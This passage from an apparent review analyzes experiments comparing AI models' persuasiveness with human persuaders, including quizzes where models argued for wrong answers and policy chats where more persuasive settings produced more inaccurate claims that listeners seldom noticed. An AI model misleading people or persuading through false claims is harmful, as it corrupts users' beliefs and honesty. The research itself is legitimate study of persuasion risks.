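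The decline does not show that people become resistant to models in general. If the lead kept shrinking at the same rate, it would disappear at about the fourteenth question, but no listener answered more than ten. Listeners were also warned that their partner might mislead them, and the partner did so on about half the questions. A model that argued consistently for one plausible position might keep its advantage for longer. Researchers could test this by giving some listeners a model that always argues for the right answer and checking whether its influence still falls.

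### The follow-up with DeepSeek

Liu and colleagues then tested DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model. In this second experiment, 374 people took the quiz with DeepSeek and 185 took it alone. The researchers kept the trivia and invented-answer questions but replaced the forecasts with six questions about personal finance and twelve about conspiracy theories, half of them true. One true claim was that tobacco companies had spent decades hiding evidence of the dangers of smoking, and one false claim was that a Hollywood studio had staged the Moon landings.

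Like Claude, DeepSeek made listeners more accurate when it argued for right answers and less accurate when it argued for wrong ones. But it was significantly more persuasive than people only when it argued for wrong answers. The table shows compliance rates for the trivia and invented-answer questions, the only kinds that both experiments used.

| Answer argued for | Claude | DeepSeek | Human persuaders |
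|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 94.0% | 91.9% | 89.8% |
| Wrong | 40.0% | 34.7% | 28.2% |
| Both together | 67.2% | 62.6% | 59.3% |

DeepSeek was ahead of the human persuaders in every row, but its overall lead was only about 3 percentage points. Judging by the precision of the comparison between Claude and DeepSeek, a difference between groups this large must reach about 3.6 points to be significant, so DeepSeek may have no overall advantage or a moderate one. Claude's overall compliance rate on these questions was significantly higher than DeepSeek's, which suggests that not every capable model has as large a lead over people as Claude.

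A more serious weakness is that the follow-up had no human persuaders. Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek with the human persuaders from the first experiment, so they did not randomly assign listeners to DeepSeek or a person. The second group of participants was about three years older on average and may have differed in other ways that the researchers did not record. The comparison between Claude and DeepSeek has the same problem. The findings about accuracy are more secure because the follow-up had a new solo group to compare with DeepSeek's listeners.

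### How strong was the paid benchmark?

In the main experiment, Claude outperformed people who could earn bonuses for persuading. The experiment doesn't show how much the bonuses improved their performance, because all the human persuaders competed for the same ones. Measuring that effect would require randomly offering the bonus to only some persuaders. Comparing these results with the GPT-4 debates wouldn't isolate it either, since the debates used a different model, task and measure of persuasion.

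The £10 bonus may also have been a weak incentive. Only about one persuader in seven won it, so the average payout was around £1.40 per persuader. People who thought they had no chance of finishing in the top 50 had no financial reason to try harder. Liu and colleagues report that participants' messages to them suggested the bonus was significant to them, but those who wrote may have been unusually interested in the money.

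Luck probably weakened the incentive further. The bonus depended on the number of successful attempts, and human persuaders succeeded about 85% of the time when arguing for right answers but only 35% of the time when arguing for wrong ones. An average persuader would therefore succeed about seven times if assigned seven right answers and three wrong ones, but about five times if assigned three right and seven wrong. Some persuaders may have won or lost the bonus because of the answers they were assigned.

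In at least one of the printed conversations, the human persuader showed little effort. The question was which country lies southeast of Australia, and the persuader had to argue for New Zealand. They wrote that New Zealand "sounds better" and, when the listener asked how confident they were, replied "very". On the same question, Claude explained that the other option, New Tasmania, does not exist, and described where New Zealand and the real Tasmania are. Across all the chats, Claude's messages averaged 29 words, compared with 13 for the human persuaders.

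To match Claude, the human persuaders would have needed to influence answers about 1.75 times as much as they did. A larger bonus might have closed part of that gap, but later results suggest that money alone would not have closed all of it. Hackenburg and colleagues offered ordinary Prolific workers £10 for finishing in the top 10%, and models were still 8.2 percentage points more persuasive than those workers on political issues. Models also outperformed experts competing for prizes of up to £1,000.

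## Can expert human persuaders beat a model?

The paid persuaders in the quiz were ordinary people with a modest chance of a £10 bonus. People who argue professionally or competitively might do much better, but before 2026 there was little evidence about such experts. Project Debater scored below expert debaters, but it predates current models. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* reports an experiment with 4,955 participants in which GPT-4's political messages rivalled those of human persuasion experts and beat them on some issues. These messages were one-way, so the experts could not answer readers' doubts.

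Hackenburg and colleagues, from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and two other universities, tested experts in live conversation. Three of their four experiments (Studies 1 to 3) measured attitudes to government policy. The team has described the results more cautiously over time. Hackenburg previewed them in a Cambridge talk in March 2026, *Can AI Out-Argue a World Champion?*, subtitled "The Science of Superhuman Persuasion". The first version of the paper, in June, was titled *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*. The revised title adds "in text-based dialogue", and the conclusion now refers to "the expert humans we tested" instead of the most expert people the team could recruit.

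### The task and the models

Each of the ten policy positions included a drawback. One was that the UK should keep the monarchy even if it costs taxpayers money and means the head of state is unelected. Others were that the UK should raise the state pension age, ban social media for under-16s and return objects such as the Parthenon Marbles. The persuader tried to increase the listener's agreement in a text chat that typically lasted about 14 minutes.

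Across the experiments, the researchers used six models from four companies: Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. They told every model to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in the earlier study of 19 models by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive. In *Import AI 462*, Clark (2026) ranks both Claude models ahead of those from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes Claude, but Hackenburg and colleagues also describe Opus 4.6 as the best performer.

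### Four groups of human persuaders

The 132 random laypeople were Prolific workers chosen to resemble the UK population. They started without notice or practice, and the best 10% earned an extra £10. They serve as a baseline for the other groups and allow comparison with earlier experiments with amateurs.

Hackenburg and colleagues held a preregistered tournament before Study 1 to find unusually persuasive amateurs. Over three weeks and four elimination rounds, 1,154 Prolific workers held 9,475 conversations with a separate pool of 2,634 listeners. After each round, the researchers estimated how persuasive each contestant was and advanced the best. They invited roughly the top 10% to Study 1, and 87 took part. The idea came from forecasting research, in which tournaments have identified "superforecasters" who consistently predict events better than their peers.

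The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions and 11 continental champions, and the group had competed for an average of 8.9 years. Hackenburg and colleagues chose debaters because debate trains people to marshal a lot of evidence quickly, which earlier research suggested would work well on policy questions. The debaters also voted for the ten positions they expected to argue most persuasively, and every other group then argued for the same ten.

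For Study 3, the researchers recruited 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The canvassers approach strangers for a living and had held a median of about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

| Group | Conversations | Hourly pay | Advance notice | Paid research | Practice conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 1,108 | £12 | None | None | None |
| Tournament winners | 993 | £24 | 4 days | None | About 13 |
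| Elite debaters | 1,030 | £30 | 21 days | About 8 hours | About 5 |
| Professional canvassers | 975 | £140 | 7 days | None | None |

In each group except the random laypeople, the four most persuasive people won between £250 and £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for every conversation, equal to £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the models. A debater as persuasive as the models would have earned £15 a conversation, but the average was about £8.50. Unlike the quiz bonus, this one increased with any improvement in persuasiveness.

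### The results

The models were more persuasive than every group.

| Group | Persuasive effect (95% CI) | Models' lead (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 pp (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 pp (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 pp (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 pp (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 pp (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 pp (4.3 to 7.5) |

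Adding the two columns gives the models' effect, about 12.9 pp. That is 2.7 times the effect of the random laypeople and a little under 1.6 times that of the debaters. Expertise made a considerable difference, since an experiment with only random Prolific workers would have found a lead nearly twice as large as the one over debaters.

The tournament winners outperformed the random laypeople by 2.5 percentage points, but this difference doesn't measure talent alone. The winners also earned twice as much per hour, competed for larger prizes, knew the issues four days ahead and had already practised. Similarly, the debaters' small lead over the canvassers doesn't show that debating is better training than fundraising, because the debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them, and the two groups' confidence intervals overlap widely.

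The leads in the table are based on the models' average effect across all three studies. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared the debaters only with the models in Study 1, the models' lead was 6.0 pp rather than 4.6. The models' average effect in Studies 1 and 2 was 13.9 pp, a point higher than across all three, so they probably did somewhat worse in Study 3. If so, the canvassers trailed the models they competed with by less than 5.9 pp. The researchers also analyzed each study separately and report no meaningful differences between them.

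### Coaching the debaters

Research on board games has found that people improve after exposure to programs that play better than the best humans. Study 2 tested whether 43 of the 56 debaters could likewise learn from the models' conversations.

Hackenburg and colleagues built a coaching tool for the debaters. Debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also reread their own conversations from Study 1, each marked with how far the listener's view had moved, and see what the AI would have written in their place at any point. This was the first time they received feedback on how persuasive they were. They used the tool in two four-hour sessions, which the researchers monitored through a group chat. They then tried again to persuade people on the same issues, with the same incentives.

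After coaching, the debaters' messages were about ten words (19%) longer and contained more factual claims. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 pp (95% CI −0.5 to 2.5), which was not statistically significant. Their effect of 9.7 pp was the largest of any human group, but the models in Study 2 were still more persuasive by 4.1 pp (95% CI 2.5 to 5.7).

The models' lead over the debaters fell by 1.9 pp from 6.0 pp in Study 1. The debaters' improvement accounts for just over half of that drop, so coaching can explain no more than that. The rest came from the models, which did slightly worse relative to the control group in Study 2.

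Study 2 had no group of returning debaters who went without coaching, so the 1.0 pp gain may have causes other than coaching. The returning debaters had practiced in about 20 more conversations and had doubled their paid research to around 16 hours. The 13 who didn't return may also have been less motivated. These differences should all have made the coached group look better, which strengthens the evidence that coaching helped little. Even the top of the gain's confidence interval, 2.5 pp, is well below the original 6.0 pp lead.

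Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that training people does not appear to close the gap. Their experiment supports this only for eight hours of coaching, a short time compared with the years these debaters had spent learning to argue for judges. The feedback may also have been hard to learn from. How much a listener's view changes depends heavily on the listener, so a debater who saw that a conversation had gone well could not tell whether the arguments were the reason. Months of practice with feedback averaged over many conversations might teach more, but nobody has tried it.

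### Did any individual beat the models?

The debaters' average effect could be lower than the models' even if one or two of the world champions were more persuasive than the models. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 people who acted as persuaders in Studies 1 and 2. The coached debaters each had one estimate from before the coaching and one from after it, which brought the total to 318. The highest estimate, for a coached debater, was 9.9 pp, below the models' 13.9 pp.

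This sounds conclusive, but it depends on a statistical method called shrinkage. A random layperson held only about eight conversations and an uncoached debater about 18. With so few, a persuader who happens to meet several receptive listeners will have an excellent average, and one who meets stubborn listeners will have a poor one. Ranking people by their raw averages would largely rank them by luck. Shrinkage corrects for this by pulling each person's average towards the average of their group. The fraction of a person's distance from the group average that survives is

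(true spread)² / ((true spread)² + (chance error)²)

where the true spread is the standard deviation of real ability among persuaders, and the chance error is the standard error of one person's average.

An invented example shows how strong the correction can be. Suppose listeners' responses to the same persuader have a standard deviation of 20 pp, so an average of 16 conversations has a chance error of 5 pp. If the true spread among persuaders is 0.7 pp, the correction keeps only 0.49 / (0.49 + 25), or about 2%, of a persuader's difference from the group average. A debater whose raw average is 10 pp above the group's is then estimated to be only 0.2 pp above it. With a true spread of 3 pp, the correction would keep 26% of the difference, and the estimate would be 2.6 pp.

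The 0.7 pp figure comes from the real study. A statistical model initially estimated that elite debaters didn't differ in ability at all, so the researchers instead used the spread across all the groups, 0.7 pp, as a more cautious value. With so little spread, hardly any plausible record could have put a debater above the language models after shrinkage. The highest estimate, 9.9 pp, is barely above the coached debaters' average of 9.7 pp. The result that no one scored above the language models therefore mostly follows from the finding that persuaders differ little. That finding has a basis in the data, since averages varied no more than chance would predict, but small differences in ability are hard to measure from so few conversations.

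Hackenburg and colleagues also repeated the check without shrinkage. Three of the 318 estimates were now significantly above the models, with each tested separately using a one-sided threshold of 0.05. The researchers point out that chance would produce about 16 such results, a figure that assumes every persuader is exactly as good as the models. Finding far fewer shows that most are worse, as the group averages had already established, but it doesn't prove that the three were just lucky.

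The smallest P value among the three results was 0.010, but after a standard correction for 318 tests, a result would need a P value below about 0.00016 to be statistically significant. So there is no good evidence that any of these people beat the models. However, the check could easily have missed someone who did. In the invented example, a debater who was truly 5 percentage points better than the models would pass the one-sided test only about a quarter of the time.

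The researchers also estimated that a new persuader from any of the groups would have less than a 0.1% chance of being better than the models. This estimate assumes that ability follows a bell curve with the estimated spread, which is least reliable for the rare people at the far end. A more direct test would give a few of the best performers several hundred conversations each. In the example, 400 conversations would reduce the chance error to 1 percentage point.

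### Differences between listeners

The models' lead was significant on all ten policy positions, ranging from 3.0 to 9.6 percentage points, even though the debaters had picked positions that suited them. Hackenburg and colleagues also divided listeners in 14 planned ways by demographic, political and psychological traits, and the lead was significant in 46 of the 49 resulting subgroups.

After correction for the number of tests, only two of the 14 traits made a significant difference to the size of the models' lead. One was the listener's initial opinion. The models led by 8.7 pp among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement, compared with 3.7 pp at the 75th percentile. Part of the reason may be that a listener who already rates a position at 90 can rise by only 10 points, which leaves less room for any two persuaders to differ. Models may also be particularly good at persuading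 people who disagree.

The other trait was knowledge of the issue. The models' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 pp among less informed listeners and 5.4 pp among better informed ones. This modest difference fits the models' strategy of relying on facts, which have less effect on someone who already knows them.

### Was the contest fair to people?

The models had an advantage over the debaters because their instructions were based on far more feedback. Those instructions came from an experiment on tens of thousands of British adults, which had shown what persuades this kind of listener in this kind of chat. The debaters had about five practice conversations and didn't learn how persuasive they had been. Tournament winners learned only whether they had advanced.

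The coaching tool partly answers this objection, because it showed debaters the models' instructions and let them copy the strategy. The debaters moved toward that strategy but were still less persuasive than the models. Tested instructions are also a normal advantage of models, since anyone can reuse them, whereas each person has to learn a technique separately. The results apply to models with good instructions. The models' lead might be smaller with a casual request to argue for something, or larger with better instructions. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, notes that practical and ethical limits make it hard for experimenters to draw out everything a model can do.

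Another concern is that competitive debaters practise a different skill. They try to convince judges who hear both sides and reward rebuttal, whereas the listeners here heard one side, in private, and often had no firm case for a persuader to rebut. In *gradual disempowerment from ai in competitive debating*, a debater and judge argues that Harish Natarajan gave fewer facts than the machine in Project Debater's 2019 contest but framed and organized them better. That skill may matter more to an experienced judge than to a Prolific participant.

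*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues) tested a model in a format closer to the one debaters train for. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B faced 20 experienced debaters in 100 six-turn debates. For each anonymized debate, five raters decided who had won and gave scores from 0 to 100 on 11 dimensions. But a verdict on who won doesn't measure whether opinions changed, so it can't show whether the model or the debaters would be better at persuading a listener in private.

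Study 3 used canvassers, whose job is closer to the experiment's task because they talk to strangers one at a time and succeed only if the stranger agrees. They did no better than the debaters. However, these canvassers usually raise funds face to face, so neither expert group had much experience of changing opinions about policy by text. The study did not include people with that experience, such as volunteers who text voters for a campaign.

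Uneven dropout in Studies 1 and 2 could also have favoured the models. The Lee bounds described earlier still support the conclusion that the models led, but not the exact size of the lead. In Study 3, dropout was unrelated to the type of partner (P = 0.99), so this problem doesn't affect the lead over canvassers.

People also waited longer for a human persuader, because one had to be free, and the persuaders often held several conversations in a row. Impatient listeners or tired persuaders could have lowered the human results. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the longer wait did not alter the models' advantage and that persuaders did not become less effective over their series of conversations.

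Many listeners took part more than once. The four experiments produced 18,978 conversations from 6,923 listeners, an average of 2.7 each, although Study 4 allowed only one per person. Listeners never discussed the same issue twice within a study, but some discussed an issue again in a later one. The program assigned a partner at random each time, so more experienced listeners weren't systematically paired with models. However, a debater who takes a minute and a half to write three sentences may seem unimpressive to someone who has already talked to a model that answered in long, detailed paragraphs within a second, and random assignment doesn't remove that effect.

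The researchers' statistical model accounts for how readily each listener changes their views in general and how many conversations they had already had. They also report that the results are robust to repeated participation. The simplest way to check whether contrast between partners affects the results is to use only each listener's first conversation, when they have no earlier partner for comparison.

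### Criticism and replication

Published commentary has mostly accepted the result but questioned how widely it applies. Linch, writing for the research organization Forethought in October 2026, agrees that the models robustly outperformed experts in these experiments but calls the set-ups "quite contrived". His best guess is that AI's persuasive ability is between that of a median person and that of a median professional. This conflicts with the experiments less than it seems to, because he defines persuasion much more broadly, to include building relationships, capturing attention and shaping what a whole society takes for granted. A 14-minute chat can't measure any of these. He also says he gives more weight to his overall impression of AI's effects in the world than to the limited experimental evidence.

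In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) also accepts that models can persuade but argues that getting people's attention is harder. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) quotes the psychologist Tom Stafford, who says people can choose whether to open themselves to persuasion at all.

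People disagree about what counts as a fair contest. Study 2 also included a model that the researchers had limited to roughly human speed and message length, and the coached debaters matched it. For this reason, *gradual disempowerment from ai in competitive debating* describes the overall picture as more mixed. The tie is arguably the better result to cite for comparing skill at choosing and wording arguments. A charity or campaign deciding whom to put in front of its audience would have no reason to slow the model down, so the unrestricted comparison is more relevant to that decision.

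No independent team appears to have repeated the experiments as of early October 2026. Hackenburg and colleagues have published their analysis code and enough data to reproduce the reported results, but only 24 of the conversations. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't allow the rest to be shared, because they often contain personal data and could help someone train a more persuasive model. Outside researchers therefore can't judge how well the debaters and canvassers argued in most of the conversations. A full replication would have to recruit new experts, and it could properly test differences between individual experts by having fewer of them hold many more conversations each.

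## When models persuade more, what gives them the advantage?

The coached debaters matched a model only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person, which suggests that models lead partly because they write so much. A model can present more facts in ten minutes than anyone can type. Other possible explanations are that models sound more certain than people, reason and write better sentence for sentence, or are warmer and more patient than a stranger on the internet. Several of these could be true at once, and most of the evidence is correlational. The main exception is the experiment with the slowed-down model, because the researchers changed a suspected cause and measured the effect on the model's lead.

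### Slowing the model down

Throughput, the amount of text a persuader produces in a given time, depends on message length and reply speed. In Study 2, Hackenburg and colleagues added a restricted version of the models, with targets of 51 words and 92 seconds per message, close to the debaters' averages in Study 1. The exact delay varied randomly between messages.

A program can easily delay a message, but controlling its length is harder. When the researchers asked for a certain number of words, some models regularly wrote more and others fewer. The researchers therefore reset each model's target every day. They took the average length of its messages so far, worked out how long the remaining messages would have to be for the final average to match the debaters', and asked for that length the next day. As a formula, the new target is

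ℓ = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

where E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already completed. Suppose a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations. Its new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words, and if it complies, its final average will be 51. The method matches the average length and not each message. If the same model were still averaging 60 words after 80% of its conversations, its target would drop to 15.

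The models' final average was 55 words. The table compares them with the other persuaders in Study 2.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Turns per conversation | Unrestricted models' lead (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted models | 294 | under 1 | 6.5 | – |
| Slowed-down models | 55 | 92 | 6.4 | 4.2 pp (2.8 to 5.5) |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.7 | 4.1 pp (2.5 to 5.7) |

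The difference between the slowed-down models and the coached debaters was 0.0 percentage points (95% CI −1.7 to 1.6), so the restriction removed the models' whole lead, to within a point or two. If better reasoning or better prose had produced that lead, some of it should have remained when the models wrote short messages.

The experiment can't show whether length or speed mattered more, because the researchers changed both together. Short messages have room for fewer arguments, but a wait of a minute and a half for three sentences may also make listeners lose interest or give them time to think of objections. Listeners stayed for about as many turns as they did with the unrestricted models, so they don't seem to have given up out of boredom. To separate length from speed, researchers would need one model that writes long messages slowly and another that writes short ones immediately.

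The conditions behind the tie were also not quite equal. The slowed-down models had more turns, so they wrote about 350 words per conversation, compared with the debaters' 280. But they still had instructions to argue with lots of information, which suits long messages, and they might have done better with a strategy designed for 50-word messages.

How much the models write may not explain their whole lead over ordinary people. The slowed-down models had about the same effect as the coached debaters, 9.7 pp, which is about twice the 4.7 pp of the random laypeople in Study 1. Some of that difference may still come from volume, if the laypeople wrote less than the debaters. But the models may also have argued better than the laypeople, even though they argued no better than the coached debaters.

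### Counting claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think throughput matters because it lets a model state more facts. To test this, they measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes per conversation. An automated system extracted the claims from each message and checked them by searching the web. The unrestricted models made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed-down models about 12.

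The researchers then compared claim density with persuasive effect across 13 conditions, each a group of human persuaders or a version of a model. They used a logarithmic scale for claims, so going from 5 to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. A line fitted to the 13 conditions accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). Claims also predicted persuasive effect better than the number of words did.

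Listeners' ratings of their partners fit the same explanation. Slowing the models down took about 11.8 points, on a 0–100 scale, off listeners' ratings of both argument strength and how much they had learned. Ratings of feeling understood fell by 6.8 points, and ratings of enjoyment by 6.4. However, people who have just changed their minds may rate everything about their partner more highly, so the ratings could partly be a result of persuasion rather than evidence of its cause.

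The R² of 0.89 is weaker evidence than it may seem because it describes only 13 averages. Four of these are for groups of people, and the researchers report the same R² for those four alone. With four points, chance alone would produce a correlation that strong about 6% of the time. More importantly, the researchers didn't randomly assign the number of claims. The debaters made more claims than some other groups, but they also had more training, preparation and pay, any of which could have made them more persuasive.

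The figures for the coached debaters fit the claim-density explanation in one comparison but not in another. Coaching raised their average by 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies an increase from about 3 to 4.6. If claims account for the unrestricted models' entire 4.1 pp lead over the coached debaters, and each doubling of claims adds the same amount, coaching should have made the debaters about 0.8 pp more persuasive. That is close to the 1.0 pp gain that the researchers observed but could not distinguish from chance. On the same assumptions, the slowed-down models, with their 12 claims, should have beaten the coached debaters by about 1.9 pp. They didn't, and 1.9 pp is just outside the confidence interval for that comparison.

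Hackenburg and colleagues found further evidence of this pattern when they estimated the difference between people and models that made the same number of claims. When they excluded the slowed-down models, people were 0.9 pp less persuasive (95% CI −3.0 to 1.1), so claim density could account for most of the models' lead. When they included those models, people were 1.4 pp more persuasive (95% CI −0.1 to 3.0). Neither difference is significant, but the second suggests that skilled people may persuade more with each claim than models do.

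*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), the study of 19 models, provides better evidence that information causes persuasion. The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight sets of instructions. One told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, another told it to concentrate on facts and evidence, and others described techniques such as storytelling.

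In the preprint, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report that the instruction to use information worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 pp compared with 8.3 pp for the basic instruction. It also produced the most claims. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 per conversation with this instruction and fewer than 10 with the others. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 pp of persuasion (95% CI 0.23 to 0.38).

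Random assignment shows that the instruction made the models more persuasive, but not that the number of claims was the reason. A model that argues from evidence may also write longer, better organized or more authoritative messages. The 0.30 pp figure also doesn't apply well to models that already make many claims. At that rate, the slowed-down models should have lost 7.5 pp by making 25 fewer claims, but they lost 4.2 pp, probably because each extra claim adds less than the one before.

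It is also unclear why making more claims would be more persuasive. Each claim might persuade the listener a little. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to that listener, or listeners might take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Hackenburg and colleagues say they can't distinguish between these possibilities with their data. They also suggest that long, rapid messages may give listeners less opportunity to think of counterarguments.

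Warmth has much less support as an explanation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's own experiences and views without judging them, and moral reframing, which bases the argument on the listener's moral values. Models instructed to use either technique were significantly less persuasive than models given the basic instruction. Among the human persuaders in the 2026 experiments, those who reported relying mainly on stories, the listener's values or reflective listening did no better than those who relied on facts. The human persuaders used these approaches in 71% of conversations, and the models' lead in those conversations was 6.0 pp. Models that were slowed down seemed more human, by 7.5 points, but were less persuasive. All of this evidence comes from text chats between strangers, where warmth may be hard to convey.

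### Confident wording

Liu and colleagues offer another explanation, based on the quiz in which Claude was more persuasive than people who could earn a bonus. They counted how often persuaders used eight "maximizers", words for the extreme end of a scale (absolutely, completely, entirely, extremely, fully, perfectly, totally and ultimately). These words made up a larger share of Claude's text than of people's, and listeners complied more with persuaders who used more of them.

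The researchers connected these two facts with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference in an outcome between two groups arises through a third quantity. Claude used 0.15 more maximizers per 100 words than people did. Among listeners with the same type of persuader, each additional maximizer per 100 words was associated with about 10 more percentage points of compliance. Multiplying these two numbers gives about 1.5 percentage points (95% CI 0.8 to 2.8), the part of the difference in compliance that the analysis attributes to maximizers.

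The experiment randomized who the persuader was but not the wording, so the second number is only a correlation. A persuader who knows a subject well might write "completely" more often and also give better reasons. If the reasons did the persuading, the word would still appear to have an effect. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that maximizers may stand in for other features they did not measure. They also did not preregister the analysis.

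The maximizers themselves probably did little to persuade listeners. Claude wrote about 700 words to each listener over the whole quiz, so an extra 0.15 per 100 words amounts to about one more maximizer. Confidence may still have helped Claude, but these eight words are at best a rough measure of it. The list leaves out "definitely", for example, which Claude used repeatedly in the printed conversations.

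Maximizers also account for less than a fifth of Claude's lead. When Liu and colleagues analyzed several features of the text together, they attributed 1.4 points to maximizers and 4.8 to the number of words. Only the maximizer result was significant; the interval for word count ran from −1.4 to 10.9. Claude wrote so much more than people did that the analysis could hardly separate the effect of length from that of talking to Claude. The quiz is therefore not evidence against volume as an explanation, and the best estimate for volume is larger than the one for confident wording.

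DeepSeek, the model in the follow-up quiz, used maximizers even more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall. Liu and colleagues suggest that its confident style helped, but that other features of its writing made it less persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues did not find this pattern in their 2026 experiments on policy. The models used fewer maximizers than people, fewer "boosters", such as "very" and "really", and fewer hedges, such as "maybe" and "probably". Adjusting for all three kinds of word did not reduce the models' lead.

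This rules out the possibility that models led in those experiments because they used more emphatic words, but confidence could still matter in a quiz. Quiz questions have correct answers, so a listener with three minutes to choose between two options may reasonably go with whoever sounds surer. Nobody can be sure in the same sense that the state pension age should rise. Researchers could test the effect of confidence by having one model present the same facts confidently to some listeners and tentatively to others.

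### GPT-4's brief arguments

Salvi and colleagues ran debates in 2023 and 2024 that help test whether models persuade more because they write more. They limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences per stage, and it wrote less than its human opponents. They also instructed it not to address its opponent directly unless the opponent did so first.

GPT-4's arguments relied heavily on logic and factual knowledge, and were more analytical and harder to read than people's. People told more stories, offered more support and trust, and appealed more to what they had in common with their opponents. They also used "I" and "you" more often, although GPT-4's instructions explain part of the difference in "you". Claude's messages in the quiz were also complex, requiring about eight years of schooling to read by one standard formula, compared with three and a half for the human persuaders' messages. Complex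 writing might signal expertise, but neither experiment tested whether it persuades.

Without personal data, GPT-4 had no significant lead over people, plausibly because its replies were short. A model that can write only two sentences has no advantage in volume, and the slowed-down models later tied with coached debaters under a similar restriction. The comparison is inexact because GPT-4 was an older model and faced ordinary participants, whom the slowed-down models seem to have outperformed.

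The debates with personal data complicate this explanation. GPT-4 wrote just as briefly in them, yet it was significantly more persuasive than ordinary human opponents. If personal data made the difference, a persuader can apparently make up for writing less by choosing the right argument. But the published evidence that the data made the difference has become weaker. The original article reported a significant difference between GPT-4 with and without the data (P = 0.04). In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) attribute this result to a calculation error and give a corrected P value of 0.07, with an interval for the difference in odds from −2.9% to +127.6%.

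The correction makes it harder to conclude that one GPT-4 group only matched people while the other beat them. Both may be imprecise measurements of the same ability. Averaging them gives GPT-4 odds of persuading about 1.5 times those of its human opponents, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.1 to 2.0, judging from the published intervals. If so, GPT-4 was somewhat more persuasive than ordinary people even though it wrote less, so writing more can't be a model's only advantage over amateurs. The debates can't show whether GPT-4's advantage came from its reasoning, its style or the personal data. Salvi and colleagues suggest testing instructions that make GPT-4 rely less on logic and offer more support and trust.

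### Are the claims true?

If models persuade by stating many facts, the accuracy of those facts matters. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had a model with web search score 466,769 claims from their study of 19 models, from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). On a sample of the claims, its scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). The average score was 77, and 81% of the claims scored above 50, the researchers' threshold for counting a claim as accurate.

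Accuracy tended to fall when persuasion rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The same instruction lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. The table shows other changes the researchers tested.

| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims that were accurate |
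|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 pp | −12.5 pp |
| Using a second model to pick the most persuasive reply | +2.3 pp | −2.2 pp |
| Further training on persuasive conversations | +0.3 pp (not significant) | +4.9 pp |
| Telling Llama 3.1 405B to make information up | −0.7 pp (not significant) | −2.5 pp |

The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy varies. Choosing the most persuasive reply reduced accuracy only slightly, whereas the newer version of GPT-4o was much less accurate than the earlier one. OpenAI had trained the newer version differently for its own reasons, so that training may have affected persuasion and accuracy separately. Larger models were not reliably more truthful either. In one study, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for GPT-3.5, a much older model.

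False claims might persuade better than true ones, perhaps because a model can invent exactly the statistic it needs. Or they might be a by-product of making many claims, since a model that runs out of well-established facts may use doubtful ones. The last row of the table favours the second explanation, because telling Llama to make things up did not make it more persuasive. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also compared conditions with similar numbers of claims and found no sign that conditions with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive.

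The researchers estimated that a model combining the most persuasive settings would make about 22 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% would be inaccurate. The averages across the study were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. A listener would then hear six or seven inaccurate claims instead of about one, but also around 15 accurate ones instead of five, and so could come away with more false beliefs as well as more true ones.

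In the 2026 experiments, which add a comparison with people, Hackenburg and colleagues report that some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasive effect. Counting only the accurate claims predicted the effect less well than counting all claims, with an R² of 0.75 instead of 0.89. If false claims had done nothing to persuade, leaving them out should have improved the prediction.

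Listeners rarely seemed to notice inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were as strongly correlated as accurate ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot.

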